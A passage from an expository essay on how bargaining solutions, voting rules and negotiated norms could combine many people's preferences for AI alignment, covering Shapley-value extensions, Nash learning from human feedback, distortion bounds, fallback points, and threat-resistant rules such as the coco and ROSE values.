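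Harsanyi also said that the solution is unique for two parties, for pure bargaining and for parties who can pay each other, but that other cases with three or more parties can have more than one solution. Diffractor looked for an example in Harsanyi's paper and in the paper Harsanyi cited for the claim, but couldn't find one. If such cases do occur, the designer of an AI system would need another rule to choose between the solutions, and each party would have a reason to argue for the solution that favoured it.

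### Rival extensions of the Shapley value

Harsanyi's solution is one of several ways to extend the Shapley value to parties who can't pay each other. McLean's handbook survey, *Values of non-transferable utility games* (2002), covers several families of these extensions. Two important alternatives are Shapley's own 1969 extension and the consistent value of Michael Maschler and Guillermo Owen. All three rules give the Nash solution in pure bargaining and the Shapley value when payments are possible. Their results can differ when some parties could make a deal without the others but couldn't pay each other.

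Ju and Vidal-Puga, in *Decentralized multilateral bargaining*, give an example about making coffee. A has coffee beans, B has water and C has sugar. All three together can reach any division of utility that adds up to 1. A and B can make coffee without C, but unsweetened coffee is worth only half as much to A, so their utilities must satisfy 2*u*ₐ + *u*ᵦ ≤ 1. No other coalition can make coffee. If no one's utility can fall below zero, the three rules give:

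| Rule | A (coffee) | B (water) | C (sugar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley's extension | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Harsanyi's solution | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Consistent value | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.08 |

Shapley's extension takes the exchange rates between utilities from the whole group's frontier, where they are one for one, and values every coalition at those rates. A and B can reach a total of 1 without C by giving all the coffee to B, who doesn't mind drinking it unsweetened, so C seems to contribute nothing. But A and B can't get 0.5 each without sugar, because B has no way to compensate A.

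Harsanyi's solution uses the same utility weights but counts only divisions that A and B could actually reach. Their equal dividends are 1/3 each, since 2/3 + 1/3 = 1. All three players share the remaining 1/3 of the full total equally, so A and B get 4/9 each and C gets 1/9.

The consistent value takes each coalition's prices from that coalition's own frontier. As with the original Shapley value, the parties join in every possible order, and each takes as much as it can while leaving the earlier ones with what they already have. If B joins first, A second and C third, B gets nothing, A takes 0.5, and C takes the remaining 0.5. If A joins first and B second, B takes all the coffee, leaving nothing for C. Averaging over all six orders gives the figures in the table.

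Harsanyi's solution is awkward here because it assumes that A and B would get 1/3 each without C, but if C didn't exist, the same rule would give A 1/4 and B 1/2, the Nash solution for two parties. C's arrival therefore lowers B's utility from 0.50 to 0.44, even though the sugar makes the group better off overall. The other two rules leave B at 0.50.

The example also shows that Diffractor's definition sometimes has no solution. Diffractor requires every coalition to maximize its total at the common prices, while Hart requires this only of the whole group. A and B's total is largest when B drinks everything, but they then get (0, 1) instead of the equal shares that the definition also requires. The two ways of dividing a payoff are still equivalent, because the proof never uses Diffractor's extra requirement. The conflict can't arise with two parties, but Hart's definition is safer for larger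 groups.

Axioms do little to settle the choice between Shapley's extension and Harsanyi's solution. As Hart explains, Robert Aumann characterized the first and Hart the second with almost the same axioms, including efficiency, independence of utility units and a limited form of additivity. Aumann's axioms apply only to what the parties finally receive, whereas Hart's also apply to what they would receive in every smaller coalition. To choose between the rules on this basis, you would have to decide whether the hypothetical payoffs in smaller coalitions should also satisfy the axioms.

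### The Roth and Shafer examples

The economists Alvin Roth and Wayne Shafer criticized these rules with examples where the results seem plainly wrong. *Values for Games without Sidepayments* (Roth, 1980) criticizes both Harsanyi's solution and Shapley's extension.

A game similar to Roth's shows the difficulty. A and B can get 0.5 each by working together. If either works with C instead, that party gets 0.1 and C gets 0.9. Only one pair can form, although all three parties may agree to choose it by lottery. A and B both do best with each other, so they seem to have little reason to involve C. But when the parties' utilities are added with equal weights, every pair has a total of 1, and so does the whole group. Shapley's extension therefore treats the parties as interchangeable and gives them 1/3 each. That would make sense if C could transfer some of its 0.9 to A or B, but the game doesn't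 allow transfers.

*Non-Symmetric Cardinal Value Allocations* attributes Shafer's examples, which involve people trading goods, to one person's greater willingness to substitute one good for another. With fixed weights on each person's utility, a coalition can raise its weighted total by giving that person goods the others don't want. Shapley's extension then rewards that person as if the others could collect their part of the gain. The rule can also treat identical people differently. If you add a copy of one trader and give the copy's utility zero weight, the original keeps a share and the copy gets nothing.

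Aumann (1985) responded to both sets of examples in *On the Non-Transferable Utility Value*. Roth (1986) replied under the same title, and Aumann (1986) published a rejoinder. One possible defence of Shapley's extension is that A can't be sure B will hold out for a deal with A. Suppose C offers A the 0.1, and A expects to get nothing if B accepts a similar offer first. A should accept if the chance that B will hold out is below 20%. If C offered 0.4, the threshold would be 80%. The defence is therefore reasonable when C can offer nearly as much as B, but weak in the original game, where A and B would need only a little trust in each other.

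In *Nontransferable Utility Games and Markets*, Hart (1985) calculated Harsanyi's solution for Roth's and Shafer's examples and found that the difficulties disappear. In the game above, it gives A and B about 0.47 each and C about 0.07. C's share is small because members of a coalition get equal dividends, so C can't get more than 0.1 from a pair whose other member gets only 0.1. A and B could still do slightly better without C, but the result is much closer to what most people would expect. This is a good reason to prefer Harsanyi's solution to Shapley's extension for AI systems where utility can't be transferred between users or goals.

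### Evidence from models of bargaining

Harsanyi drew a different lesson from the dispute. In *Comments on Roth's Paper* (1980), he argued that cooperative solutions in general often run into difficulties like these, and that the best way to avoid them is to model the bargaining step by step.

Hart and Mas-Colell (1996), in *Bargaining and value*, did this for any number of parties. A randomly chosen party makes a proposal, and the talks end if everyone else accepts it. After a rejection, the parties usually start another round with a new random proposer, but there is a small chance that the rejected proposer must leave with nothing while the others continue. The procedure leads to the Shapley value when the parties can make payments, to the Nash solution in pure bargaining, and to the consistent value in general. Hart and Mas-Colell also show that, within a certain class of variations, any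 version that produces the Shapley value when payments are possible must produce the consistent value when they aren't.

A procedure outside that class can favour a different rule. In Ju and Vidal-Puga's procedure, nobody has to leave. The parties take turns proposing complete plans, which specify what every possible coalition would receive, and groups form around the plans they accept. If they don't all agree on one plan, they usually start again in a new random order, but sometimes the talks end and each group has to carry out its own plan. As the chance of the talks ending this way approaches zero, the expected result approaches Shapley's extension. Ju and Vidal-Puga list whether a similar procedure exists for Harsanyi's solution as an open question, so his solution, which handles Roth's examples best, lacks the kind of support he recommended.

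Another argument for the consistent value starts from a simple idea of fairness. In *Conditional Random Dictatorship and the Value of a Bayesian Cooperative Game*, Salamanca gives each party an equal chance to dictate the outcome, as long as the others are still willing to take part. If A and B make coffee without C, A would dictate (0.5, 0) and B would dictate (0, 1), which average to the Nash solution of (0.25, 0.5). Salamanca extends this principle to parties with private information, and the consistent value is a special case of the resulting rule. The rule is therefore relevant to an AI system that must rely on its users to say what they want, although it doesn't remove their incentive to misreport when nobody can check.

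## The case for voting or negotiated norms instead

Every rule so far starts from the parties' utility functions, but developers of language models rarely have these. They usually have a record of which of two answers each annotator preferred. Some researchers would treat these choices as votes. Others think AI systems should be aligned with norms that the people affected could agree on, rather than with preferences.

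### Treating feedback as votes

Social choice theory is the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one collective decision. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers who train a model on conflicting feedback are already making such a decision, in a way that outsiders can't easily inspect. They want developers to decide openly whose feedback to collect, what form it should take and how to combine it. In one of their proposals, several people rank the possible answers to a prompt, a voting rule merges the rankings, and the reward model learns from the merged ranking. Nobody has to say how much better one answer is than another, so there is no need to compare one person's units of utility with another's.

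The choice of voting rule can still decide the outcome. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, here called X, Y and Z:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | X | Y | Z |
| 4 | X | Z | Y |
| 9 | Y | Z | X |
| 4 | Z | X | Y |
| 2 | Z | Y | X |

Twelve of the 23 prefer X to Y, 13 prefer Y to Z, and 15 prefer Z to X, so each answer loses to another by majority vote. Conitzer and colleagues apply the first three rules below, and the last two choose at random:

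| Rule | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Two points for each first place, one for each second | Z |
| Instant runoff | Drop the answer with the fewest first places and recount | X |
| Ranked pairs | Ignore the narrowest majority in the cycle | Y |
| Random dictatorship | Draw one voter and use their first choice | X 35%, Y 39%, Z 26% |
| Maximal lottery | Choose odds that no rival can beat on average | X 27%, Y 64%, Z 9% |

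Standard reward learning behaves like the Borda count under idealized conditions, and adding a near-copy of one option can change the winner of a Borda count. Suppose 52% of annotators prefer X to Y, and a paraphrase of Y is added that everyone likes slightly less than Y. X's supporters rank the paraphrase third and Y's supporters rank it second. With two points for first place, one for second and none for third, X averages 1.04 points and Y averages 1.48. Y now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about X and Y. Language models often produce paraphrases. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone has to define how close two answers are.

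They also describe a more basic failure. If the reward model must score answers with a simple formula, such as a weighted sum of fixed features, it can rank one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first. This can happen because the formula is fitted to all the comparisons at once, and the best overall fit may get the unanimous one wrong. This should worry developers who defend a single score on Harsanyi's grounds, since his argument depends on respecting unanimity.

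### Nash learning from human feedback

The maximal lottery is the basis of a training method called Nash learning from human feedback. In this method, two policies answer the same prompt, and the winner is the policy whose answer a randomly chosen annotator prefers. The developer looks for a Nash equilibrium of this game, which is a policy that no rival can beat more than half the time. The method is unrelated to the Nash bargaining solution, and it uses neither a fallback point nor a product of gains.

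In the example, X beats Y by one vote and loses to Z by seven. The maximal lottery picks Y seven times as often as Z, so a rival that always answers X ties with it on average. A rival that always answers Y, or always answers Z, also ties with it on average.

Nash learning and Nash bargaining can give very different results. If 51% of people prefer X to Y and those are the only options, Nash learning produces X every time. If everyone has equal weight and each person's fallback is their worse option, Nash bargaining produces X 51% of the time and Y 49% of the time.

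Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, point out another drawback of always siding with the majority. If the chatbot let each user pick between two answers, it could satisfy almost everyone by offering X and Y, but a model trained by Nash learning would offer X twice. They prove that the highest win rate that can be guaranteed with *k* answers is *k*/(*k* + 1), or two thirds with two answers. In some cases Nash learning can't guarantee much more than half, however many answers it offers.

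### Population-proportional alignment

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object that both reward learning and Nash learning can switch completely from one answer to another when a small shift in support changes which one has a majority. They propose population-proportional alignment, which requires each answer's probability to be at least a guaranteed fraction of the share of people who rank it first. They also limit how much a group can raise the probability of its favourite answer by misreporting its preferences, and this limit depends on the group's size.

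Random dictatorship meets both requirements perfectly, but it needs everyone's first choice, which comparisons between pairs of answers don't always reveal. Suppose half the annotators rank the policies from the running example in the order P, Q, R and the other half rank them R, Q, P. Every comparison splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them Q, P, R and half rank them R, P, Q, so the comparisons can't show whether the annotators' first choices are P and R or Q and R.

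Kim and colleagues therefore work out which first-choice shares are consistent with the comparisons, then build a policy close to them. Among the 23 voters, anyone who ranks X first must prefer X to Z, and only eight people do, so at most eight rank X first. The same reasoning gives limits of 11 for Y and 10 for Z. The true numbers of first choices for X, Y and Z are 8, 9 and 6. For example, choosing in proportion to the limits would give X 28%, Y 38% and Z 34%. Each answer would then have at least 79% of the probability that exact proportionality requires.

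This is an improvement for minorities, but the guarantee counts only first choices. In the running example, A's favourite is P and B's is R, so exact proportionality means tossing a coin between P and R, although A and B would both prefer Q to the coin toss. A voting rule can't reliably select this compromise without information that Q is nearly as good as R for B.

### How much voting can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this kind of loss in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio between the highest average utility any policy could achieve and the average utility of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while a distortion of 2 means people might get only half the average utility that was possible.

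If people always choose the answer they prefer, their choices say nothing about how strongly they prefer it. The worst-case loss then grows with the number of answers, at least as fast as its square root, even if the voting rule may randomize. Gölz and colleagues assume instead that people make mistakes, and make more of them when they are nearly indifferent. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, someone chooses *x* over *y* with probability

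1 / (1 + *e*^(−*β*(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)))),

where a larger *β* means fewer mistakes. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which developers also use in ordinary reward learning, but here each person has their own utilities.

The mistakes carry information about how strongly annotators prefer one answer to another. Suppose half the annotators share A's preferences and half share B's, with utilities scaled from 0 to 1 and *β* equal to 5. Between P and Q, A's group chooses P 82% of the time, but B's group chooses Q 98% of the time, so Q wins with 58% overall. Q also beats R with 64%, because B's group often chooses Q by mistake. Majority voting therefore selects Q, the compromise, whereas both contests would be tied if nobody made mistakes.

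Some loss is still unavoidable if each person makes only one comparison. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, state the limit found by Gölz and colleagues as

(*β*/2) × (*e*^*β* + 1) / (*e*^*β* − 1).

| *β* | Chance of choosing a perfect answer over a worthless one | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
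| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

Nash learning reaches this limit, which is about *β*/2 when *β* is large. Standard reward learning has a distortion of at least about *β*, twice as much, and its upper bound grows with the square of *β*. Developers usually keep the trained model close to the original. Nash learning keeps its guarantee under that constraint, but the distortion of reward learning can grow exponentially with *β* and has no upper limit for some ways of choosing which answers to compare.

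These results are a good argument for Nash learning over ordinary reward learning if the aim is to maximize average utility. But they don't show that voting avoids comparing utilities between people. Average utility requires a common scale, and in this model the scale comes from assuming that everyone has the same *β*. A careless annotator with strong preferences looks the same as a careful one with weak preferences. Someone who chose voting because utilities can't be compared between people has no reason to accept distortion as a measure of success.

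Developers could also collect better data, since the lack of information about utilities is partly a result of how they ask for feedback. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but the product of utilities favours the first answer. One comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from an evenly divided one, because both produce the same split. Asking each person twice would help, because indifferent people would often change their answers, whereas people with strong preferences would repeat them. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to work out the mix of preferences in the population and then maximize any measure of welfare, including the Nash product.

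### Impossibility theorems

Voting also has problems that better data about rankings can't solve. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that when there are at least three options, no rule for combining rankings meets all of the following conditions unless one person dictates the result:

- The rule works for any set of individual rankings and always produces a consistent collective ranking.
- If everyone prefers X to Y, so does the group.
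- The group's preference between X and Y depends only on how individuals rank X against Y.

Economists call the last condition independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it differs from Nash's axiom of the same name, which concerns removing options from a bargain. A related theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite implies, as Conitzer and colleagues put it, that every reasonable voting rule sometimes gives people an incentive to misreport their preferences.

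Most defenders of voting respond to Arrow's theorem by giving up independence of irrelevant alternatives, as the Borda count does. Rules based on utilities can satisfy a version of this condition. A weighted sum with fixed weights ranks X against Y regardless of Z, and so does the Nash product once the fallback is fixed. But these rules need more information, either about how people's units compare or about what happens without an agreement. Arrow's theorem is a reason to use that information when it is available.

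Amartya Sen's liberal paradox is harder to escape, because it concerns preferences about other people's lives. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a prudish person and a lewd one with a single controversial book. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let the lewd person read it. The lewd person would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it than have nobody read it. If each may decide whether to read the book, the prude won't and the lewd person will. Yet both would prefer that the prude read it instead. Respecting their liberty therefore conflicts with their unanimous preference.

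Many disagreements about chatbots have this form, since people care about what a chatbot tells others. Bargaining theory can at least describe the situation. If each person's right to choose determines what happens without a deal, the lewd person reads the book, and both would gain from a deal in which the prude reads it instead. Whether anyone should enforce such a deal is a separate question.

### When people don't need a common answer

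If people care only about the answers they receive, a developer may be able to avoid the conflict. Brodkey and colleagues consider two equally common types of user and two answers, where each type values a different answer at 1 and the other at 0. Any policy that treats everyone alike has an average utility of one half, but a policy that recognizes the types can raise the average to 1 by giving everyone the answer they want.

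In practice, a user may belong to several groups but receive only one answer. Brodkey and colleagues developed a training method that gives every group a guarantee at once, measured against the best policy that treats all the group's members alike. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. Distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Both figures are far below the theoretical worst cases, but coffee is an easy test because people don't care which coffee strangers drink.

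### The argument against aggregating preferences

Giving everyone their own answer doesn't work when one person's use of an AI system harms someone else. For these cases, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose norms in place of combined preferences. They reject four theses that they find throughout work on alignment:

- People act roughly as if they were maximizing a utility function.
- Rational agents, including AI systems, should maximize expected utility.
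- Aligning a system with one person means satisfying that person's preferences.
- Aligning a system with several people means satisfying their combined preferences.

Their case against the last thesis begins with what developers measure. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted short stories. Their answers may show that the feature would be popular, but not that the model should have it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto. Similarly, most annotators may not notice that a phrase insults a minority, whose members know much more about the harm it does. Someone who favours adding up utilities could accept both points, since a full account of people's interests would include the harm. The examples are better evidence against treating annotators' answers as utilities than against Harsanyi's theorem.

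They also argue that a single AI system trying to satisfy everyone's combined preferences would face much the same problems as a centrally planned economy, and would probably be considerably less efficient than many separate systems. They add that no developer able to build such a system would have an incentive to make it impartial. These objections are persuasive against one system that plans for all of humanity, but less so against a company that wants to average its users' ratings of a chatbot.

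Proponents of negotiated norms would have the people affected negotiate standards for each role that AI systems play. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and an assistant would help its user within limits that protect others. Negotiators would only need to agree on a limited set of rules, which is easier than ranking every possible outcome. Self-interested parties could accept the rules because each benefits from the others' restraint.

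A system that follows voted or negotiated norms may not maximize any utility function, so Harsanyi's theorem doesn't apply. But it can still do things nobody wants, such as waiting at a red light on an empty road while its only passenger is in a hurry. People often tolerate this because simple rules are easy to follow and check. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) treats simpler procedures as approximations of what a fair negotiation would produce, for use when a system lacks the time or information to work out the ideal agreement.

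### How far norms depend on bargaining theory

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list bargaining theory among the fields their programme needs, and cite Kalai and Smorodinsky on how to keep cooperation stable. They also allow that an agreement might be fair simply because everyone gains relative to a fair starting position and the terms treat similar parties alike.

Many policies can meet that condition. For example, both parties might gain from norm Q, but also from a policy that follows Q three quarters of the time and norm R the rest, with A preferring the first and B the second. To choose between them, the negotiators need a further principle, and the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions are all proposed principles of this kind. Negotiators who state a norm in words still make this choice, but less visibly.

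Zhi-Xuan and colleagues lean towards a more demanding idea, associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, that norms should be justifiable to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. This doesn't require utility functions or a formula, and it can exclude some bargains that everyone would accept only because their alternatives are worse. But deciding whether an objection is reasonable requires comparing one person's burden with another's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept such comparisons in clear cases, such as when one person's refusal to wear a mask would make someone else severely ill. They object to comparing everything on a single scale, so they disagree with utilitarians less than their rejection of all four theses suggests.

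They also consider what happens if people can't agree. Where a system has little effect on outsiders, each party can run its own, losing only the benefit of cooperating. They admit disagreement is more dangerous when systems do harm outsiders, and hope the parties would at least negotiate minimum safety standards. But a developer who can release a product without anyone's consent has much less to lose if talks fail than the people the product would harm.

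Their other answer is virtual bargaining, which uses the norms people would agree to if they negotiated. This saves the time and effort of real negotiations and can fill gaps in real agreements. But working out what people would agree to still requires assuming what each of them would get without an agreement.

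## Fallback points and threats

The fallback point, which is what the parties would get without an agreement, can matter as much as the bargaining rule. In the running example, policies P, Q and R are worth (10, 0), (7, 5) and (0, 6) to A and B, and the Nash bargaining solution selects Q when the fallback is (0, 0). If A finds a way to get 6 alone, the fallback becomes (6, 0) and the product to maximize becomes (*u*ₐ − 6) × *u*ᵦ. Q then scores only 1 × 5 = 5. A lottery with a one-third chance of P and a two-thirds chance of Q is worth (8, 3.33) and scores about 6.67, the highest possible. B's utility falls by a third, from 5 to 3.33, even though every policy is worth the same as before.

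Because Q is a corner of the frontier, small changes to the fallback don't move the outcome. It stays at Q until A's fallback passes 4, after which A gains half a unit for every unit its fallback rises. If instead B can manage alone, with a fallback of (0, 5), the outcome moves to (3.5, 5.5), and A gets half of what it gets at Q. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is no more stable, since moving the fallback to (6, 0) shifts it from (7.35, 4.41) to (8.26, 2.90). A weighted sum with fixed weights ignores the fallback, so the designer avoids the difficult choice of where to set it, but a party can end up worse off than it would be alone.

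### Defaults in a moral parliament

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, built a tool that simulates a moral parliament, in which delegates for different worldviews divide a charitable budget. Nash bargaining is one of the methods a user can choose. In an online discussion, a member of the team said that the results of Nash bargaining were very sensitive to the default, and that real bargains could be rare with plausible defaults. Any delegate who was happy with the default had far more bargaining power than the others.

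The team's first default let each worldview spend its own share of the budget if talks failed. Each worldview often had a project well suited to it, so every delegate did better under this default than under any change to it and had no reason to bargain. Setting the default to a neutral zero made compromises possible, but many worldviews would have done better spending their own share.

This is one person's impression, and the team didn't publish a study of it, but simple arithmetic supports it. Suppose one worldview counts everyone's suffering and another cares only about what happens locally. The same team member compared two options, here called X and Y, under two defaults:

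| Default | Gains from X | Gains from Y | Product for X | Product for Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | (2, 10) | (4, 6) | 20 | 24 | Y |
| Worst possible outcome | (10,002, 12) | (10,004, 8) | 120,024 | 80,032 | X |

Y is two units better than X for the first worldview in both rows. Those two units double its gain when gains are measured from the status quo, but raise it by only 0.02% when gains are measured from the worst possible outcome. An increase that small barely changes the product, so the worldview that fares worst under the fallback loses nearly all its influence.

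### Choosing a fallback

For people, the status quo is the obvious fallback point because everyone can observe it. But it protects those who are already doing well, since anyone content with it can refuse a deal that changes much. Using "no future at all" as the fallback gives the same power to anyone who would welcome that. If even one person wants nobody to exist, every outcome with people in it is worse for him than the fallback, so no deal can benefit everyone and the Nash rule selects a world without people.

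The maximin payoff is the most a party can guarantee itself whatever the others do. It seems a more neutral fallback point, since nobody ends up with less than this guarantee and almost any deal improves on it. It is a reasonable measure of a company's position when the company can walk away from a contract, but for one member of humanity, it is what she would get if everyone else alive tried to make her life as bad as possible. The more vulnerable she is to such treatment, the weaker her claim in the bargain.

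A LessWrong proposal for AI systems with many users is designed to avoid these problems by starting from smaller groups. If there is only one person, the system does whatever is best for her. For a larger group, it first finds the solution for each subgroup that leaves out one member, in a world where that member doesn't exist. Each person's fallback is the lowest utility she gets in any of those solutions, including the one where she doesn't exist. The system then applies the Nash rule.

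Suppose one person gets a utility of 1 from existing and 0 otherwise, and a misanthrope loses 1 for every person who exists. The misanthrope's fallback is −1, because the first person lives if the misanthrope is left out of the bargain. The first person's fallback is 0, since nobody lives if they are the one left out. If *p* is the first person's chance of living, the Nash product is *p* × (1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is one half. With *n* people who want to exist and one misanthrope, each of them lives with probability *n*/(*n* + 1), or 99% if *n* is 99.

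That is much better than an empty world. But the expected number of people who don't get to live is also *n*/(*n* + 1), so a single misanthrope prevents almost one other person from living, on average, however many others there are. A commenter was also uneasy about a calculation that makes people disappear. The proposal's author suggested that the system could keep everyone in the world and leave out only one person's preferences, but admitted that hostile preferences might then produce fallbacks worse than death. Both versions ignore people's ability to hurt each other, so nobody gains from acquiring that ability.

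Moral theories have no status quo to return to and no means of protecting themselves. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that we just need to pick a fallback that gives satisfactory results. The fallbacks they suggest are doing nothing, the worst result for each theory, and a random dictator, which chooses each theory's top-ranked option with a probability equal to the decision-maker's credence in that theory.

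If the worst-result version covers every option, adding policy T, worth (0, −20), moves the fallback to that point and the Nash solution from Q to P. Nobody would choose T, but including it makes B appear to have a great deal to lose. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that considering only options on the Pareto frontier avoids this.

Using a random dictator as the fallback has a different drawback, which is that credence counts twice, once in the fallback and once in the bargaining weights. With 90% credence in A and 10% in B, the fallback is (9, 0.6) and the Nash rule gives about (9.58, 0.71), compared with (9, 1.67) when the fallback is (0, 0). The less likely theory, B, loses more than half its utility.

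If a fallback point is chosen because it gives answers that seem right, the bargaining model does little to justify those answers. This is less of a problem for people and companies, where the fallback can be an estimate of what would happen without a deal. Nobody observes the conflicts that a deal prevents, so the best evidence for that estimate is probably what happened in similar negotiations that failed.

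### Why the coco value rewards threats

A party may also be able to change the fallback. Kalai and Kalai use a distinction by Harsanyi and the economist Reinhard Selten between fixed threats, where the situation determines what happens without a deal, and variable threats, where each party can commit in advance to some form of retaliation. The coco value and Harsanyi's solution are for variable threats. Both are based on imagined contests in which hurting the other side increases your lead as much as helping yourself.

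Suppose Bob acquires a device that can destroy $1,000 of Alice's money at no cost to him. His lead in the contest rises by $1,000. Half of the lead goes into his coco value, so he gains $500 and she loses $500 without Bob having to use the device. If Alice and Bob are the hot-dog sellers from earlier, her coco value falls from $150 to −$350 and his rises from $100 to $600.

As Kohlberg and Neyman's example showed, a threat gains a party less if carrying it out would also hurt that party. If using the device cost Bob $400, his lead would rise by only $600 and he would gain $300. Bob therefore has reason to look for a weapon that is cheap to use and that Alice can't defend against. Alice can respond by building an equally powerful device. The two devices then cancel out in the contest and the payments return to their original levels, but both sellers have paid for weapons.

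Applied to humanity, the many-party version would give more to groups that could do more damage to the rest if they tried. For this reason, Diffractor opposed adopting Harsanyi's solution automatically.

The problem comes from monotonicity in strategies, the axiom that gaining an extra action never hurts a party. Take the simplest case, where Bob can either do nothing, leaving both parties with $0, or destroy $1,000 of Alice's money. The coco value gives Alice −$500 and Bob $500. Kalai and Kalai's proof, applied to this case, shows how their axioms require it:

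1. Suppose Bob can only use the device, but Alice has a button that overrides it and leaves her with −$500 and Bob with $500. Bob finishes $1,000 ahead whatever she does. By payoff dominance and shift invariance, his value must be at least $1,000 more than hers. The largest possible total is $0, so he gets at least $500.
2. Now let Bob do nothing if he likes. An extra action can't hurt him, so he still gets at least $500.
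3. Take away Alice's button. Losing an action can't help her, and the largest total is still $0, so Bob's share can't fall.

The second step is the weak one. If Bob's only option is to use the device, it is like a natural hazard, and Alice may as well pay to stop it. But she has a good reason to refuse to pay once he can also leave the device alone.

The game of chicken gives another reason to doubt the axiom. Two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. If one car has no steering wheel, any sensible opponent will swerve, but if it has one, the opponent can demand that they take turns swerving. Being able to steer leaves the driver worse off, which is not obviously unfair. Giving up the axiom may give parties reason to hide what they can do, but keeping it gives them reason to look for new ways of doing harm, which seems much worse.

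### Is it wrong to reward threats?

One commenter on Diffractor's posts argued that there may be no real problem. The commenter attributed our revulsion at the imagined contests partly to empathy, which a person's utility function already includes. If hurting Alice by $1,000 would feel as bad to Bob as losing $400, his threat gains him $300 instead of $500. If it would feel as bad as losing $1,000, the threat gains him nothing. The commenter attributed the rest of the revulsion to morality, seen as the result of bargains people have already made. On this view, imagining everyone's threats feels like discarding those agreements and starting again, which nobody wants, but that reluctance doesn't show that the rule is wrong about what a bargain from scratch would look like.

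This is a reasonable defence of the coco value as a description of bargaining power, but a much weaker reason to build the rule into an AI system. Parties who know the rule will apply can prepare for it, and it rewards them for finding ways to hurt each other that do less harm to themselves. The defence also assumes that the parties have empathy and existing agreements, which two AI systems deciding whether to merge might lack.

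Another objection to the coco value is that its threats aren't believable. Bob chooses his retaliation only because he expects Alice to give in. If talks sometimes failed, he would wish he had chosen differently. The usual reply is that if Bob can bind himself in advance, he may do best by promising to retaliate, because Alice will then give in. But Alice can also bind herself, by promising never to give in. If both do so, Bob carries out his threat, and both may be worse off than if neither had made a promise.

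### Falling back on an equilibrium

Diffractor first tried to fix this by allowing only fallbacks that the parties would be willing to carry out. The fallback is a Nash equilibrium, in which each party's strategy is the best for itself given what the others are doing. The parties then choose the actions with the largest total payoff and split the gain over the fallback equally. If using Bob's device costs him even a cent, he never uses it in equilibrium, so owning it earns him nothing.

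The main problem is that a game can have several equilibria. The hot-dog sellers have three in which neither chooses at random:

| Alice's place | Bob's place | Fallback | Result after splitting the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | Airport | (200, 50) | (200, 50) |
| Beach | Beach | (100, 50) | (150, 100) |
| Airport | Beach | (100, 100) | (125, 125) |

Bob gets $50, $100 or $125 depending on which equilibrium the sellers start from, so they now disagree instead about which equilibrium that should be.

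Diffractor preferred correlated equilibria, in which each party follows instructions from a shared random signal and nobody gains by disobeying them. A computer can find one efficiently, whereas finding a Nash equilibrium is hard in general. The set of correlated equilibria is also convex, which makes it easier to analyse. But it includes every Nash equilibrium and every mixture of them, so there are even more fallbacks to choose from. With three or more parties, someone must also decide whether those outside a coalition would act together or separately.

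A tiny change in one party's preferences can also change the fallback and greatly reduce the other party's payoff. Suppose Alice can only make payments, while Bob chooses between two options. The first is worth $0 to Alice and $41 to Bob, written (0, 41), and the second is worth (60, 20). If talks fail, Bob takes the first. The second option's total value is $39 higher, so splitting the gain equally gives Alice $19.50 and Bob $60.50. Now suppose Bob gets a third option worth (−100, 41.02). He prefers it to the first by two cents, so it becomes the fallback, and Alice's payoff falls by about $50, to −$30.51.

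### The ROSE value

The ROSE value is Diffractor's second attempt. In the simplest case, Alice can only pay Bob. He can get 41 without her help, so she offers him 21, plus a cent to make it worth his while, if he chooses (60, 20) instead. Ignoring the cent, she ends up with 39 and he gets 41.

The coco value gives Bob more. It starts by giving each of them 40, half of the total of 80. Bob's best lead in the contest is 41, from (0, 41), and half of that lead is then moved from Alice to Bob, so Alice gets 19.5 and Bob gets 60.5. If Bob gains a new option worth (−100, 30), his best lead rises to 130 and the coco payoffs become −25 and 105. The new option is worse for both of them than (0, 41), so Bob can use it only as a threat. It does not change the ROSE value.

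| Rule | Original options | With (−100, 30) added | With (−100, 41.02) added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coco value | (19.5, 60.5) | (−25, 105) | (−30.51, 110.51) |
| Equal split from Bob's best option | (19.5, 60.5) | (19.5, 60.5) | (−30.51, 110.51) |
| ROSE value | (39, 41) | (39, 41) | (38.98, 41.02) |

In this simple setting, Diffractor proves that ROSE is the only rule that meets five conditions. The parties obtain the largest possible total, neither gets less than its maximin payoff, duplicate actions make no difference, and Bob never loses by having more actions. The fifth condition is threat resistance, which requires that nothing change if Bob gains the power to destroy any amount of either party's utility for free. The proof works like this:

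1. Suppose Bob can choose only between (60, 20) and a button worth (39, 41). Alice gets at least 39 if she pays nothing, and Bob can guarantee himself 41. The largest total is 80, so the result must be (39, 41).
2. Let Bob also destroy utility for free. By threat resistance, the result stays the same.
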